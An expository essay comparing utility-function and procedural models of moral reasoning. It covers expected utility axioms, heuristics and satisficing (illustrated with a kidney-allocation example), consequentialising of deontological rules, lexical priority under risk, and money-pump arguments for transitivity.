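# Moral reasoning as procedures or as a utility function, and how moral heuristics can be combined

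## What is the difference between a utility function and a moral procedure?

Moral judgement means deciding whether an act is right or wrong, or which of several acts would be best. Most people use a mixture of rules such as "keep your promises", habits picked up from family and colleagues, and rough tests such as asking how they would feel on the receiving end. Much formal work in economics, decision theory and moral philosophy instead describes choice using a single function that gives every outcome a number. The best act is the one whose outcome has the highest number.

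In *Moral Satisficing* (2010), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer traces the numerical approach to Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that a doubter should decide whether to believe in God by weighing the value of each possible consequence by its probability. The utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, belongs to the same tradition, as does the modern economic theory of rational choice. The social scientist Herbert Simon questioned this approach in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), writing that there was no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity make such calculations, or could.

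The question of whether a utility function or a moral procedure fits human ethics better is partly factual and partly philosophical, and a fair amount of the argument depends on what those terms mean.

### From a ranking to a number

A preference ordering ranks options from better to worse, with ties allowed. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that whenever a person can rank a finite set of options without gaps or loops, some utility function matches the ranking. Many different functions will match it, because only the order matters at this stage. Someone who ranks three outcomes can number them 1, 2, 3 or 1, 2, 300.

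Most serious choices involve risk, and there the order is not enough. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁ × u(O₁) + p₂ × u(O₂) + …

where u(O₁) is the utility of the first possible outcome and p₁ its probability. Averages of this kind mean nothing if the numbers carry only an order. Take an even chance between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, which averages 3, and an even chance between outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Now relabel the 5 as 10. The order of the four outcomes is the same as before, but the second gamble averages 5 and has jumped ahead.

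The philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to give meaning to the gaps between the numbers. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three-quarters, then Bangkok is three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75; if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but the ratios between the gaps stay the same whichever we choose.

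Because of this arbitrariness, preferences alone do not justify adding one person's utility to another's. Two people can have the same preferences over all options and lotteries, even though one thinks Cardiff is wonderful and the other thinks it is only the least bad option. A moral theory that sums welfare across people therefore needs something besides preferences to set a common scale.

### The four axioms

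In the 1940s von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that preferences over gambles fit the expected utility formula exactly when they satisfy four conditions, or axioms.

Completeness holds when the person can compare any two options, even if only to judge them equally good. Two investment portfolios are fairly easy to compare, but it is much harder to choose between making two more people literate and letting two more people reach the age of sixty, where someone may have no view.

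Transitivity rules out loops by requiring that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. A car buyer who compares each pair of cars on whatever feature stands out can violate this condition. The buyer might rank B at least as high as A for speed and C at least as high as B for safety, but prefer A to C for its looks.

Continuity requires that, for any bad, middling and good outcome, some gamble between the bad and the good is exactly as attractive as getting the middling one for certain. Many people balk at this when the bad outcome is their own death and the good one is a gain of $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross the street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which means accepting a minuscule chance that a car will kill them.

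Independence means that the choice between two gambles should not depend on what they have in common. In the 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais devised the standard example of choices that violate it. One version uses a draw from 100 numbered tickets. The first choice is between a sure $2,400 and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure money. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and many people switch to the option with the $2,500 prize. The switch violates independence because the only change was to tickets that pay the same under both options.

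A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Whether reason requires anyone to obey the axioms is a separate dispute. The theorem concerns the pattern of a person's preferences, not the thinking behind them, so she could satisfy every axiom without ever calculating an expected utility. The outcomes need not be money or her own welfare, so an altruistic person can have a utility function too.

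### Procedures, heuristics and satisficing

A procedure is a sequence of steps that leads from a description of a case to a verdict. *Simple heuristics* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) describes a decision tree that sorts incoming heart attack patients into high and low risk with at most three yes/no questions. Sometimes the first answer is enough to classify the patient, and the doctor never weighs the answers against each other. One question is whether the patient is older than 62.5, and the answer is the same for a patient of 63 as for a patient of 90.

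A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, whereas a procedure is a series of steps for reaching a choice, which may or may not involve numbers. The two are not strictly alternatives, because calculating expected utility is itself a procedure in which one lists the outcomes, multiplies each one's utility by its probability, adds the results for each option, and compares the totals. The disagreement is over whether a single set of scores guides people's moral verdicts, or ought to, or whether people reach those verdicts through steps that no such scores guide. Whether a theorist could always construct the scores afterwards is a separate question.

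Heuristics are the procedures most at odds with the numerical approach. Gigerenzer defines a heuristic as a process that ignores part of the available information and does not compute a maximum. He stresses that this definition concerns only the process. Whether a heuristic gives better or worse results than a full calculation has to be determined case by case. He thinks that much, but not all, moral behaviour rests on heuristics, often the same ones that coordinate social life in general, such as doing what most of one's peers do.

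Simon introduced the idea of satisficing. In its narrow sense, it means choosing the first option that meets an aspiration level, which is the least the chooser will accept. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) describes the basic method: the chooser sets an aspiration level, searches until an option meets it, and, if none does within a set period, adjusts the level and searches again. Gigerenzer uses the word more loosely, for any reliance on heuristics instead of maximising. The narrow sense is more useful because it refers to one definite method.

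Simon gave the example of a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable and takes the first offer above that. Treating $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory can be sensible, even though $25,000 is better, because offers may come one at a time and she may have to take or refuse each before she sees the next. Simon showed how to calculate the ideal acceptance price for each day, but the seller would need virtually complete information about the probabilities of all later offers. Without it, she sets a high acceptance price at first and adjusts it as offers come in. Sellers using either method take the first offer above some price, so an onlooker could not tell from a single sale which method the seller had used.

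Satisficing also works when values have no common unit. Simon mentions a person comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige. She can set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets them all, without converting prestige into dollars.

### Two patients and one kidney

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. Patient A would gain 12 years of life from the transplant, has no dependents and has waited 2 years. Patient B would gain 8 years, has one dependent and has waited 7.

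The hospital could use a utility function that is a weighted sum, with 1 point per life year gained, 1 per dependent and 0.2 per year waited. A scores 12 + 0 + 0.4 and B scores 8 + 1 + 1.4. Or it could use a tally, which counts the considerations favoring each patient without weighting them. A patient gets one point for gaining more life years than the other, one for having dependents and one for having waited over 6 years.

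| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Life years gained | 12 | 8 |
| Dependents | 0 | 1 |
| Years waited | 2 | 7 |
| Weighted sum | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| Tally | 1 | 2 |

A gets the kidney under the weighted sum, and B gets it under the tally. Both models use the same complete table, so missing information doesn't explain the difference.

The weighted sum depends on the size of each difference, while the tally depends on whether a threshold is crossed. In the weighted sum, A's four extra life years are worth 4 points, and B's dependent and longer wait offset only 2 of them. If A stood to gain 30 years instead of 12, A's lead would grow from 2 points to 20, but the tally would still favor B by 2 to 1. If B had waited 5 years instead of 7, B's weighted sum would fall only from 10.4 to 10 and A would still have the higher sum, but the tally would be tied.

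The weighted sum and the tally both depend on choices that the table of facts doesn't settle. If a dependent were worth more than 3 points, or a year of waiting more than 0.6, the weighted sum would favour B as well. The tally also involves choices, such as drawing the line at six years rather than eight. It therefore seems wrong, or at least premature, to treat the weighted sum as the neutral measure and the tally as a crude approximation to it.

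The weighted sum can easily include risk. If A's transplant has a 70% chance of success and B's has a 90% chance, and a failed transplant counts as 0, the expected utilities are 8.68 and 9.36, so B comes out ahead. The tally has no place for probabilities unless someone invents a further point for them. It does end with a comparison of two totals, so the border between heuristics and maximising is not perfectly sharp, but it counts as a heuristic because it ignores how large the differences are. A satisficing rule would not compare the patients at all. It would go down the list and give the kidney to the first person who would gain at least 5 years and has waited at least 5, which also picks B.

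### What "fixed" adds

People who model ethics with a utility function often also assume that the function is fixed before anyone considers a particular case. The case then adds only the facts to which the function is applied. In the example, the hospital wrote down its weights of 1, 1 and 0.2 before it looked at either patient.

A fixed function can give different verdicts in different circumstances, because the circumstances can be among its inputs. But assuming the function is fixed rules out a person who works out what matters, or changes her mind about it, while thinking a case through. Simon listed a "stable system of preferences" among economists' assumptions about rational agents. He doubted it because, for example, people don't know how much they like cheese until they have eaten some.

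Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, a paper on how AI systems might learn what people value, raises a related objection using a case from American property law. Landowners traditionally owned everything above their land, without limit. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the change in 1946, presumably because landowners lost little by it and everyone else gained a new way to travel. Sotala argues that a bare ranking, with "ownership extends upwards indefinitely" somewhere near the top, does not contain the reasons behind it and so gives no guidance on when to revise it. This is a good objection to bare rankings, but it is weaker against a function whose inputs are the reasons themselves, such as the landowner's use of the land and the public's ability to travel, because that function might have reached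 the new verdict without any revision.

Procedures can also be fixed. The tally's six-year cutoff was set before B appeared, just as the weights were. Being fixed and giving scores are separate properties, so an argument against one is not by itself an argument against the other.

### How people judge, what is right, and what is useful

Arguments about utility functions often confuse three different questions: how people do judge, what makes acts right, and which model is useful for a given purpose. If a weighted sum predicted the choices of the hospital's doctors very well, and interviews then revealed that the doctors decide by counting points, neither discovery would settle who ought to get the kidney.

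Organ donation shows the gap between the first two. Gigerenzer reports that only about 28% of Americans and 12% of Germans had signed a donor card, while 99.9% of the French and Austrians were potential donors. French and Austrian law presumes consent unless a person opts out. He argues that most people in all four countries follow the same heuristic, which is to leave the default alone. An online experiment by Johnson and Goldstein supports this explanation: more than 80% of the participants ended up as donors when donation was the default, and only half as many when it was not. This is a persuasive account of behaviour, but a difference in defaults does not make donation a duty in Austria and optional in Germany, and Gigerenzer does not claim that it does. He explains what people do and advises them on how to reach a goal they already have, but he leaves the choice of goals to others.

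The axioms of expected utility have a similar limit. They constrain how preferences fit together but not which preferences are worth having, so a consistent torturer can satisfy all four. Anyone who claims that the right act is the one with the highest expected utility must defend a particular utility function on moral grounds, and even then calculating expected utility might not be the best way to choose. *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents* describes a model in which people follow general maxims, which they may override in specified circumstances, as an approximation to choosing the act with the best consequences. The paper proposes this model both as a new moral standard and as a description of how people behave. It is legitimate to propose both, but data on behaviour would support only the description.

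How useful a theory is depends on what it is used for. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory's assumptions need only be good enough for "the purpose in hand", and that we should check this by testing its predictions. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) objected that Friedman and his allies considered only one purpose, explaining the economy in aggregate. Someone who wants to know how a firm makes decisions can observe the firm, and a theory that gets those decisions wrong is then false.

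Artinger and colleagues describe a study of the online used-car market that partly supports both men. A standard equilibrium model fitted the average price and the spread of prices across the market, but it did not capture how dealers set prices over time. A version of Simon's heuristic did this better. In this heuristic, a dealer starts with a high price, holds it for a fixed period, then cuts it, usually by a set amount, until the car sells. The heuristic also explains why two nearly identical cars on the same lot can have different prices when one has been there longer.

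## Can every moral rule be rewritten as a utility function?

Many moral rules don't look like scores for outcomes. A rule against lying, for example, concerns what the speaker does, and someone can break it while leaving everybody better off. Some philosophers still think a well-chosen ranking of outcomes can reproduce the verdicts of any plausible moral theory. They call rewriting a theory this way consequentialising, after consequentialism, the view that an act is right when no available alternative has a better outcome. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes James Dreier's 1993 description of the method, which is to take whatever features of an act a theory treats as relevant and build them into the consequences.

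### A rule against lying, step by step

Suppose the rule is never to lie, whatever the consequences. Ann is deciding whether to lie now. If she does, nobody involved will lie again. If she stays honest, she will tell two lies tomorrow and other people will tell three. The rule still requires her to stay honest now.

To turn the rule against lying into a ranking of outcomes, we have to count the lie itself as part of the outcome, along with what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes it as standard practice to define an act's outcome as everything that would be the case if the agent performed it. We can then subtract a point for each lie, and the ranking depends on whose lies we count and when.

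| | Ann lies now | Ann stays honest now |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's lies now | 1 | 0 |
| Ann's lies tomorrow | 0 | 2 |
| Other people's lies | 0 | 3 |
| Score if all lies count | −1 | −5 |
| Score if only Ann's lies count | −1 | −2 |
| Score if only Ann's lies now count | −1 | 0 |

If a utility function counts every lie, it ranks lying above honesty when one lie by Ann would prevent five others. Making the value relative to the agent, so that only Ann's lies count in her ranking, doesn't fix this, because lying once now could prevent her from lying twice tomorrow. Honesty ranks highest only if the value is also relative to the time at which she chooses.

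The size of the penalty matters too. If a lie subtracts one point and a happy listener adds two, Ann should lie to please people. A large finite penalty may be enough for a rule with exceptions. It could be bigger than the value of sparing someone embarrassment but smaller than the value of saving a life. An absolute rule needs a penalty that nothing can outweigh, through either infinite disvalue or lexical priority. Lexical priority here means comparing options first by Ann's present lies and using other considerations only to break ties.

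The result is a family of functions. Bob needs a different one from Ann, and Ann needs a new one tomorrow.

### Why rewrite a moral theory at all?

Douglas Portmore wants to keep the idea that it can't be wrong to bring about the best outcome, which many people find attractive in utilitarianism. He also wants to avoid utilitarian verdicts such as permission to kill an innocent person for a slight gain in total happiness. He argues that each agent can rank outcomes differently because people have a special responsibility for their own acts. This is his defence against the suspicion that the different rankings are a trick for getting the verdicts one wanted. For example, someone who can keep his own promise, or break it so that two other people keep theirs, ought to prefer keeping his own. Dreier makes a similar point about parents, who can fittingly prefer their own children's safety to that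 of other people's children.

Dreier and Jennie Louise argue that if every plausible theory has a consequentialist version that gives the same verdicts, the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals doesn't matter much. Dreier thinks the two versions differ only in notation, like a temperature in Celsius and the same temperature in Fahrenheit. He accepts that the rewriting also works in reverse. A utilitarian theory becomes Kantian if we add that an act shows proper respect for humanity exactly when it produces the most happiness.

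Schroeder points out in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that these two arguments undermine each other. Portmore needs the rewritten theory to be more attractive than the original, and therefore a different theory, while Dreier needs the two to be the same. And if "the best outcome" just means the one most worthy of choice, the attractive idea behind utilitarianism becomes a tautology.

Seth Lazar puts the verdicts of his non-consequentialist moral theory into a form that decision theory can handle because this makes the theory easier to extend to cases of imperfect information. Doing so does not commit him to any view about why acts are right or wrong.

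### The trivial function

A much quicker way to get a matching function is to give 1 to every option the rule selects and 0 to the rest. In the kidney example, the tally picked patient B, so B scores 1 and A scores 0. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes a general version, the "Footian Procedure", named after Philippa Foot, which ranks the outcome of every permissible act above the outcome of every impermissible alternative.

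This works for almost any rule, even a silly one such as a hospital giving kidneys to patients in alphabetical order. But nobody can work out the scores without first applying the rule, so the function adds nothing to the rule as a way to make decisions or predict them. The existence of a matching function alone is therefore no evidence that a person is maximising anything.

The trivial function also deals with one choice at a time. It is much harder to find a single, fixed ranking of outcomes that matches the rule in every choice.

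### Brown's three conditions

Brown proves that some theories have no such ranking. He represents a moral theory by its verdicts: for each agent and each finite set of possible outcomes, the theory picks out the ones that are right to choose. A theory counts as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking whose top members are the right options in every choice. Brown shows that a theory passes this test if and only if it meets three conditions:

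- Agent neutrality: the right options in a given set are the same whoever is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: every set contains at least one right option.
- Dominance: if A is right and B is wrong in one choice, B is never right in any choice where A is available.

Any single ranking clearly meets all three. To prove the converse, Brown builds a ranking from choices between two options, counting B as at least as good as A if B is right when only A and B are available. Because there are no dilemmas, any two options can be compared. The main step is to rule out loops in the ranking.

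Suppose B is right in a choice between A and B, and C is right in a choice between B and C, but C is wrong in a choice between A and C. Then A must be right in that last choice, and by dominance C is wrong whenever A is available, including when all three are. B can't be right among the three, because C would then be wrong whenever B is available, but C is right against B alone. A can't be right either, because B would then be wrong whenever A is available, but B is right against A alone. So all three options are wrong, which contradicts the condition that there are no dilemmas. Dominance also ensures that the ranking built from pairs gives the correct verdicts for larger sets, and agent neutrality means the same ranking works for everyone.

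Robert Nozick's theory of rights is not agent-neutral. On this view, nobody may violate a right, even to prevent more violations by others. Suppose only Ann violates a right in one outcome, and only Bob does in another. Ann must choose the second outcome, and Bob must choose the first. The rule against lying has the same structure, so its rewritten version fails Brown's test.

Brown considers the reply that goodness can vary from person to person. He objects that there is then no single thing that everyone ought to maximise. The theory's verdicts don't determine how outcomes in Ann's ranking compare with outcomes in Bob's, so if one combined ranking fits, many do. This is a fair point about what to call "consequentialism". It matters less for whether a person's ethics fits a utility function, because in decision theory a utility function belongs to one person.

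Moral dilemmas are harder to represent with a utility function. If violating a right is always wrong, and every option open to Ann violates somebody's right, she has no right option. But if each of a finite number of options is assigned a utility, at least one has the highest, so the function always makes some option right. Brown argues that allowing incommensurable outcomes doesn't help, because an option must be permissible if no other is better. Martin Peterson has suggested ranking the outcomes in a loop, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that each has something above it. This gives the verdict that every option is wrong, but numbers can't be ordered in a loop, so no utility function can represent the ranking. Dreier answers that theories with such dilemmas are implausible. He may be right, but that is a moral argument against the theories and doesn't show how to rewrite them.

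Brown's example of a theory that violates dominance is a satisficing version of utilitarianism, on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. Among options worth 120, 100 and 80, the cut-off is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the one worth 80 is wrong. If we replace the 120 with a 60, the cut-off falls to 80, and the option worth 80 becomes right even though the option worth 100 is still available. This happens because the cut-off depends on the best option available. With a fixed aspiration level, like the price that Simon's house seller would accept, we could give 1 to every acceptable offer and 0 to the others, and the scores would never need to change.

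Some permissions cause the same trouble. Most people think someone may give her last aspirin to a stranger with a mild headache, even if her own is severe and the total amount of pain will be greater. Theodore Sider's "self-other utilitarianism" allows this by making an act right if it is best for everyone taken together, or best for everyone except the agent. Brown tests it on three outcomes:

| | Well-being of the agent | Well-being of the other person |
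|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

When all three are available, A is right because it is best overall, B is right because it is as good as A for the other person, and C is wrong. When only B and C are available, both are right because their totals are equal. Whether C is right therefore depends on whether A is available, even though B is right in both cases. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* still classes Sider's theory as consequentialist, although it uses two rankings rather than a single utility function.

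### The guest and the cake

The economist Amartya Sen gave a more everyday example of choices that depend on the menu. A guest likes cake but thinks it rude to take the largest slice. She takes the small slice when offered small and medium, but the medium slice when a large one is also available. No fixed scores for the slices can match both choices, since the first requires small to score above medium and the second requires the reverse.

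The usual reply is that we have described the outcomes badly. Taking a medium slice when a larger one is left is a different outcome from taking a medium slice that is the largest on the plate. Suppose the small, medium and large slices are worth 1, 2 and 3, and we subtract 10 for taking the largest on the plate. With two slices, small scores 1 and medium scores −8. With three, small scores 1, medium 2 and large −7. This function matches both of her choices and, unlike the trivial function, predicts what she will take from a plate she hasn't seen yet.

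In another of Sen's examples, someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would decline if the acquaintance also offered cocaine. The extra option is evidence about the host. Ordinary expected utility can easily represent this choice, because the offer changes what she expects tea with this host to involve, not how much she values a quiet cup of tea. The cake example is harder to represent because the guest learns nothing new, and the larger slice matters only because of manners.

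Including the menu in the description of the outcome can go too far. If every detail of the menu counts, no outcome ever appears on two menus, so every pattern of choices fits some utility function and we are back to the trivial function. The redescription of the cake is better because it adds only one feature, which the guest herself would mention if asked why she left the larger slice.

### A ranking with no numbers

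Brown's theorem concerns rankings of outcomes rather than numerical utilities. The difference matters only when there are infinitely many outcomes, because finite rankings of this kind always have a matching utility function. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu used the example of lexical priority to show that a consistent ranking may have no utility function.

Suppose a government ranks policies by how much liberty they protect and uses wealth only to break ties. A policy (x, y) has liberty x and wealth y, each of which can be any number from 0 to 1. Suppose also that some function u assigns every policy a number, with higher numbers for higher-ranked policies.

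For any level of liberty x, the policy (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0), and there is a gap between them on the number line. At any higher level of liberty x′, even the poorest policy is better than the richest at x, so u(x′, 0) is greater than u(x, 1). The gap for x′ therefore lies entirely above the gap for x, and no two gaps overlap.

Every gap on the number line contains a fraction, so we can pick one from each, and these fractions are all different because the gaps don't overlap. But we can arrange all the fractions in a list, with a first, a second, a third and so on, and no such list can include every point between 0 and 1. There are therefore more levels of liberty than fractions, so u cannot exist.

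The proof fails if the first consideration takes only values that we can list, such as a number of deaths. The philosopher Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, discusses the view that one death is worse than any number of mild headaches. We can match it by giving one headache a utility of −1, two headaches −1½, three −1¾ and so on, and giving a death −2. With d deaths and h headaches, the formula is:

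u = −2d − 2(1 − 1/2ʰ)

The headaches never add up to the full 2 points that a death subtracts. The same idea works even if the first consideration can be any fraction. We list the fractions and reserve a gap of ½ for the first on the list, ¼ for the second, ⅛ for the third and so on, so all the gaps fit into a total length of 1. Since real measurements have limited precision, Debreu's proof probably applies to few rankings that anyone would use in practice, but it does refute the claim that every consistent moral ranking has a utility function.

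Martin Smith notes that giving each additional headache less weight has a moral drawback. The second person's headache counts half as much as the first person's, and the twentieth person's counts for almost nothing.

### Absolute rules and small risks

The formula also goes wrong when there is risk. A 10% chance of a death has an expected utility of −0.2 and a certain headache has a utility of −1, so maximising expected utility would mean running a 10% risk of killing somebody to spare one person a headache. The formula ranks outcomes correctly when they are certain, but choices between gambles also depend on how far apart the utilities are.

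Giving a death infinite disvalue avoids this result but creates another problem. Martin Smith describes a doctor with three medicines that would all cure an otherwise fatal disease. The chance of a fatal reaction is 0.2 for the first, 0.01 for the second and 0.00000001 for the third. The doctor should obviously give the third. But infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so all three medicines have an expected utility of minus infinity and are ranked as equally good.

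We can separate the medicines by giving each outcome a pair of numbers, the first for deaths and the second for headaches. A death is (−1, 0) and a headache is (0, −1). We average each number separately and compare the second only if the first is tied. The medicines then score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), so the safest ranks highest. This ranking violates the continuity axiom, so it can't be expressed as the expected value of a single number. It also makes everyday risks a problem, because the tiny chance of killing a pedestrian while driving to the pharmacy for a friend's painkillers outweighs any number of headaches.

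Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that a defender of absolute rules has only three options, all of them bad. The first is to forbid any act that has some chance of breaking the rule, which makes almost every act wrong. An absolute duty to keep promises, for example, would forbid every act, since any act might break a promise the agent has forgotten. The second is to forbid only acts that are certain to break the rule, in which case the rule almost never applies. The third is to set a threshold, so that an act is absolutely wrong if its probability of breaking the rule is above the threshold, and is otherwise weighed against other considerations in the ordinary way.

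Michael Smith and Jackson (2006) raised the problem with thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) describes their main case, in which a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and we don't know whether the skier is setting it off on purpose. Suppose killing an innocent person is absolutely wrong, killing a would-be murderer to save ten people is not, and the threshold is a 5% chance that the skier is innocent.

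Now suppose there are two such skiers on different mountains, each threatening ten people and each with an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is permissible, whether or not we shoot the other. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or about 7.8%, which is over the threshold, so shooting both is forbidden.

A defender of thresholds could reply that the rule protects each person separately. Neither skier faces more than a 4% chance of wrongful death, and shooting the second does not increase the risk to the first. This reply is reasonable for two skiers but harder to accept for a court. Huemer's example is Elizabeth Anscombe's view that knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong. If each of 300 convicted defendants has a 1% chance of being innocent, there is about a 95% chance that the court has punished at least one innocent person.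 A separate threshold for each defendant permits all 300 convictions. Most people accept courts on roughly those terms, but it is then unclear in what sense the rule is still absolute.

Uncertainty can also be a problem for rules about intentions. Ann usually knows whether she means to deceive, but Huemer reports that Jackson and Smith doubt people can be absolutely certain of their own intentions. Limiting the rule to conscious intentions would help, and a rule against lying may avoid the problem in this form. A rule against intentionally harming the innocent would still face it, because someone who is sure of what she intends may be unsure whether her target is innocent.

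Martin Smith tries to preserve absolute rules by combining the pairs of numbers with permission to ignore very small risks. He warns that ignoring every such risk could leave no outcome to evaluate. If one pill in a pile of 10 million identical pills is poisoned, the rest are painkillers, and the threshold is one in 5 million, then the chance of handing over the poisoned pill is small enough to ignore. But so is the chance of handing over any other particular pill. His solution is to ignore risks because they are abnormal, not because they are improbable. That may work, but it is very different from averaging a single utility function.

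### Are matching verdicts enough?

A utility function that gives all the right verdicts may still give the wrong explanation for them. Schroeder's main objection is that a moral theory is supposed to explain why acts are wrong as well as list which ones are. A Kantian thinks lying is wrong because it fails to treat the listener as a person who matters in her own right. In the rewritten theory, lying is wrong because outcomes that contain a lie by the agent rank low. Schroeder adds that the rewritten theory includes claims about value that are hard to believe, such as that Ann's lie today is vastly worse than an identical lie by Ann tomorrow.

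Dreier would deny that anything is missing. He doubts that we have any idea of a good outcome independent of what we ought to choose, so for him, whether we call a feature "good" or "right-making" is only a matter of words. Schroeder replies with a theory that Nozick sketched, which combines promoting happiness with strict limits on what anyone may do to human beings. Happiness comes in degrees, and one creature's gain can offset another's loss, while the limits only sort acts into permissible and forbidden. Calling happiness a good and the limits something else therefore seems natural, and not just a choice of words.

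Combining how good an act's results are and whether the act is permissible into one ranking can hide distinctions that people care about. Schroeder gives the example of a doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Many non-consequentialists would say that this is wrong even though it has a better result than any permissible alternative. A single ranking must then place the doctor's act below every permissible act. At best, it ranks just below the least good of them, next to giving slightly too little to charity. The two cases seem quite different, and they may call for different kinds of blame.

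The choice of format can also affect policy. Health economists use disability-adjusted life years, a measure of how much healthy life a population loses, to compare the cost-effectiveness of treatments. In 1996 Christopher Murray proposed adjusting the measure for people's ethical views only where there was broad agreement. He cited plenty of evidence that most people care how health is distributed, but left distribution out because he found the evidence too conflicting. Economists could have added a term for distribution, but Schroeder worries that the simplest function becomes the default and that officials then rely on its results without realising what it omits.

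Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, goes further and denies that the verdicts match. His example is Derek Parfit's gangster, who pays for his coffee only because it suits him. For a Kantian or a follower of Aristotle, the gangster does the right thing but does not act rightly, because acting rightly depends on his reasons. A ranking that leaves out his reasons misses this verdict. If the ranking includes them, the best outcome is the one in which the agent does the right thing for the right reasons, so the rewritten theory is the same as the original.

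The first half of this dilemma depends on treating "he did not act rightly" as a judgment of the act rather than of the gangster's character, which is controversial even among Kant scholars. The second half is stronger. It shows that the function would be close to the trivial one, though not that it is impossible.

Portmore and his allies answer that their critics have the order of explanation backwards, because reasons for acting come from reasons for preferring some outcomes to others. Christopher Howard objects with a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. He argues that the rewritten theory makes this killing wrong because you ought to prefer the outcome in which you haven't killed anyone yourself, which is a self-indulgent reason that has little to do with the victim. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* gives the consequentialist's reply: the victim's value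 gives you a duty to respect her, the duty gives you a reason to prefer the outcome in which you don't use her as a means, and that preference makes the killing wrong. This reply still bases the explanation on the victim, but a Kantian can fairly ask what the preference adds, since respect for her already seemed enough to explain why the killing is wrong.

Philosophers with Lazar's practical aims can accept the loss. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele built decision-theoretic models of rule-based and virtue-based ethics, and they acknowledge that the models misrepresent or obscure the justifications for the verdicts. That does little harm when the verdicts are settled and someone only needs to calculate with them, but it matters more when a new kind of case comes up. If Ann wonders whether a true but deliberately misleading statement counts as a lie, a function that subtracts points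 for lies cannot settle the question, and she will have to think about why lying is wrong.

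## Does consistency require a utility function?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that anyone whose moral preferences match no expected utility function violates at least one of its four axioms. The theorem gives no reason to satisfy the axioms, so it doesn't show that violating one is a mistake, though many economists and philosophers treat it as one.

Writers on AI safety have often cited coherence theorems as proof that an agent who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, which leaves it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) reviews the theorems they cite and finds that none proves this. Most don't mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, from statistics, does, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

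The case for the axioms therefore rests largely on money-pump arguments. These are meant to show that someone who breaks an axiom would, in some possible situation, pay for something she could have kept for free. They depend on assumptions about rational choice, and most of the dispute is about those assumptions.

### Loops in a ranking

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends all four axioms in this way. He begins with an example from 1955, in which a university dean has three contracts for a candidate: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the higher rank when the salaries differ by $500, but the higher salary when they differ by $1,000. So she prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full.

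She starts with the full professorship. She pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant post, $20 to swap that for the associate post, and another $20 to get the full professorship back. She now has the same contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer her the same trades again.

Moral procedures can produce loops too, for instance when someone prefers whichever of two options does better on most of her criteria. A charity director with a loop in her ranking of projects could end up giving up vaccine doses rather than money.

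A candidate who knows the dean's plan can stop after the first swap, with a post she likes better than her original. But foresight doesn't protect her from a different series of offers. Suppose the dean tells her in advance that she can pay $20 to keep the full professorship and end the meeting. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post for free, and if she refuses that, the assistant post, also for free.

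She reasons backwards from the last offer. She would accept the assistant post at that point, because she prefers it to the full professorship. If she turned down the associate post, she would therefore become an assistant professor, so she would accept the associate post. This means that if she refuses to pay, she will end up as an associate professor, and she would rather be a full professor with $20 less. So she pays, although she could have kept the same contract for free by refusing all three offers.

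She could resolve to refuse everything and stick to it. Gustafsson replies that she would then have to turn down a post she prefers, just to keep to a plan she no longer has any reason to follow. If she changes her preferences instead, she has given up the loop, as she should according to the argument.

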